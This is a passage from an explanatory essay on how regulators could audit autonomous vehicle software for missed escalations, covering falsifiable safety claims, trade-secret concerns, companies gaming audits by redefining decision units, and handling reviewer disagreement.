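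The list doesn't mention missed escalations, but it includes safety performance indicators, and the five measures could serve that purpose. A useful claim would be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a company might state that its cars wrongly pass school buses without escalating in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, based on 3,000 blind reviews of the current software that found no misses. If the company could show this only for daylight, the California DMV could use its new power to restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive.

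### Secrets, gaming and disagreement

The companies' concern about trade secrets is a reason to limit what they publish, but not to avoid an audit. Waymo has already let TÜV SÜD into its operations, and Tesla offered in its letter to discuss other ways of addressing Markey's concerns that would protect its information. An auditor could review the recordings in confidence and publish only the number of cases reviewed and whether the company met each limit.

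A company could also game the audit, most easily by how it defines a decision. If a car updates its plan ten times a second, a ten-second approach to a junction contains 100 decisions. A rate of 1 missed escalation in 10,000 decisions would then mean one at 1 in 100 junctions. The regulator should define the unit as one encounter, such as one junction or one school bus. The regulator should also draw the random sample itself, from a list that the company submitted beforehand and can't change.

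Disagreement between reviewers is harder to deal with. Mutzenich's team dropped 22 of its 90 street scenes because the right answer was contentious, and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* acknowledges that its experts' verdicts may be wrong. Two people should review each high-stakes case separately, with a third to settle differences, and "undetermined" should be an allowed verdict. *Who Is the Regression About?* calculates its result under two different assumptions about undetermined records. If 3,000 reviews produce 6 clear misses and 15 undetermined cases, the miss rate in the sample is between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. The disagreement hardly matters if the limit is 1 per cent, but if the limit is 0.5 per cent, the company needs better recordings or clearer rules before it can say that the agent passed.
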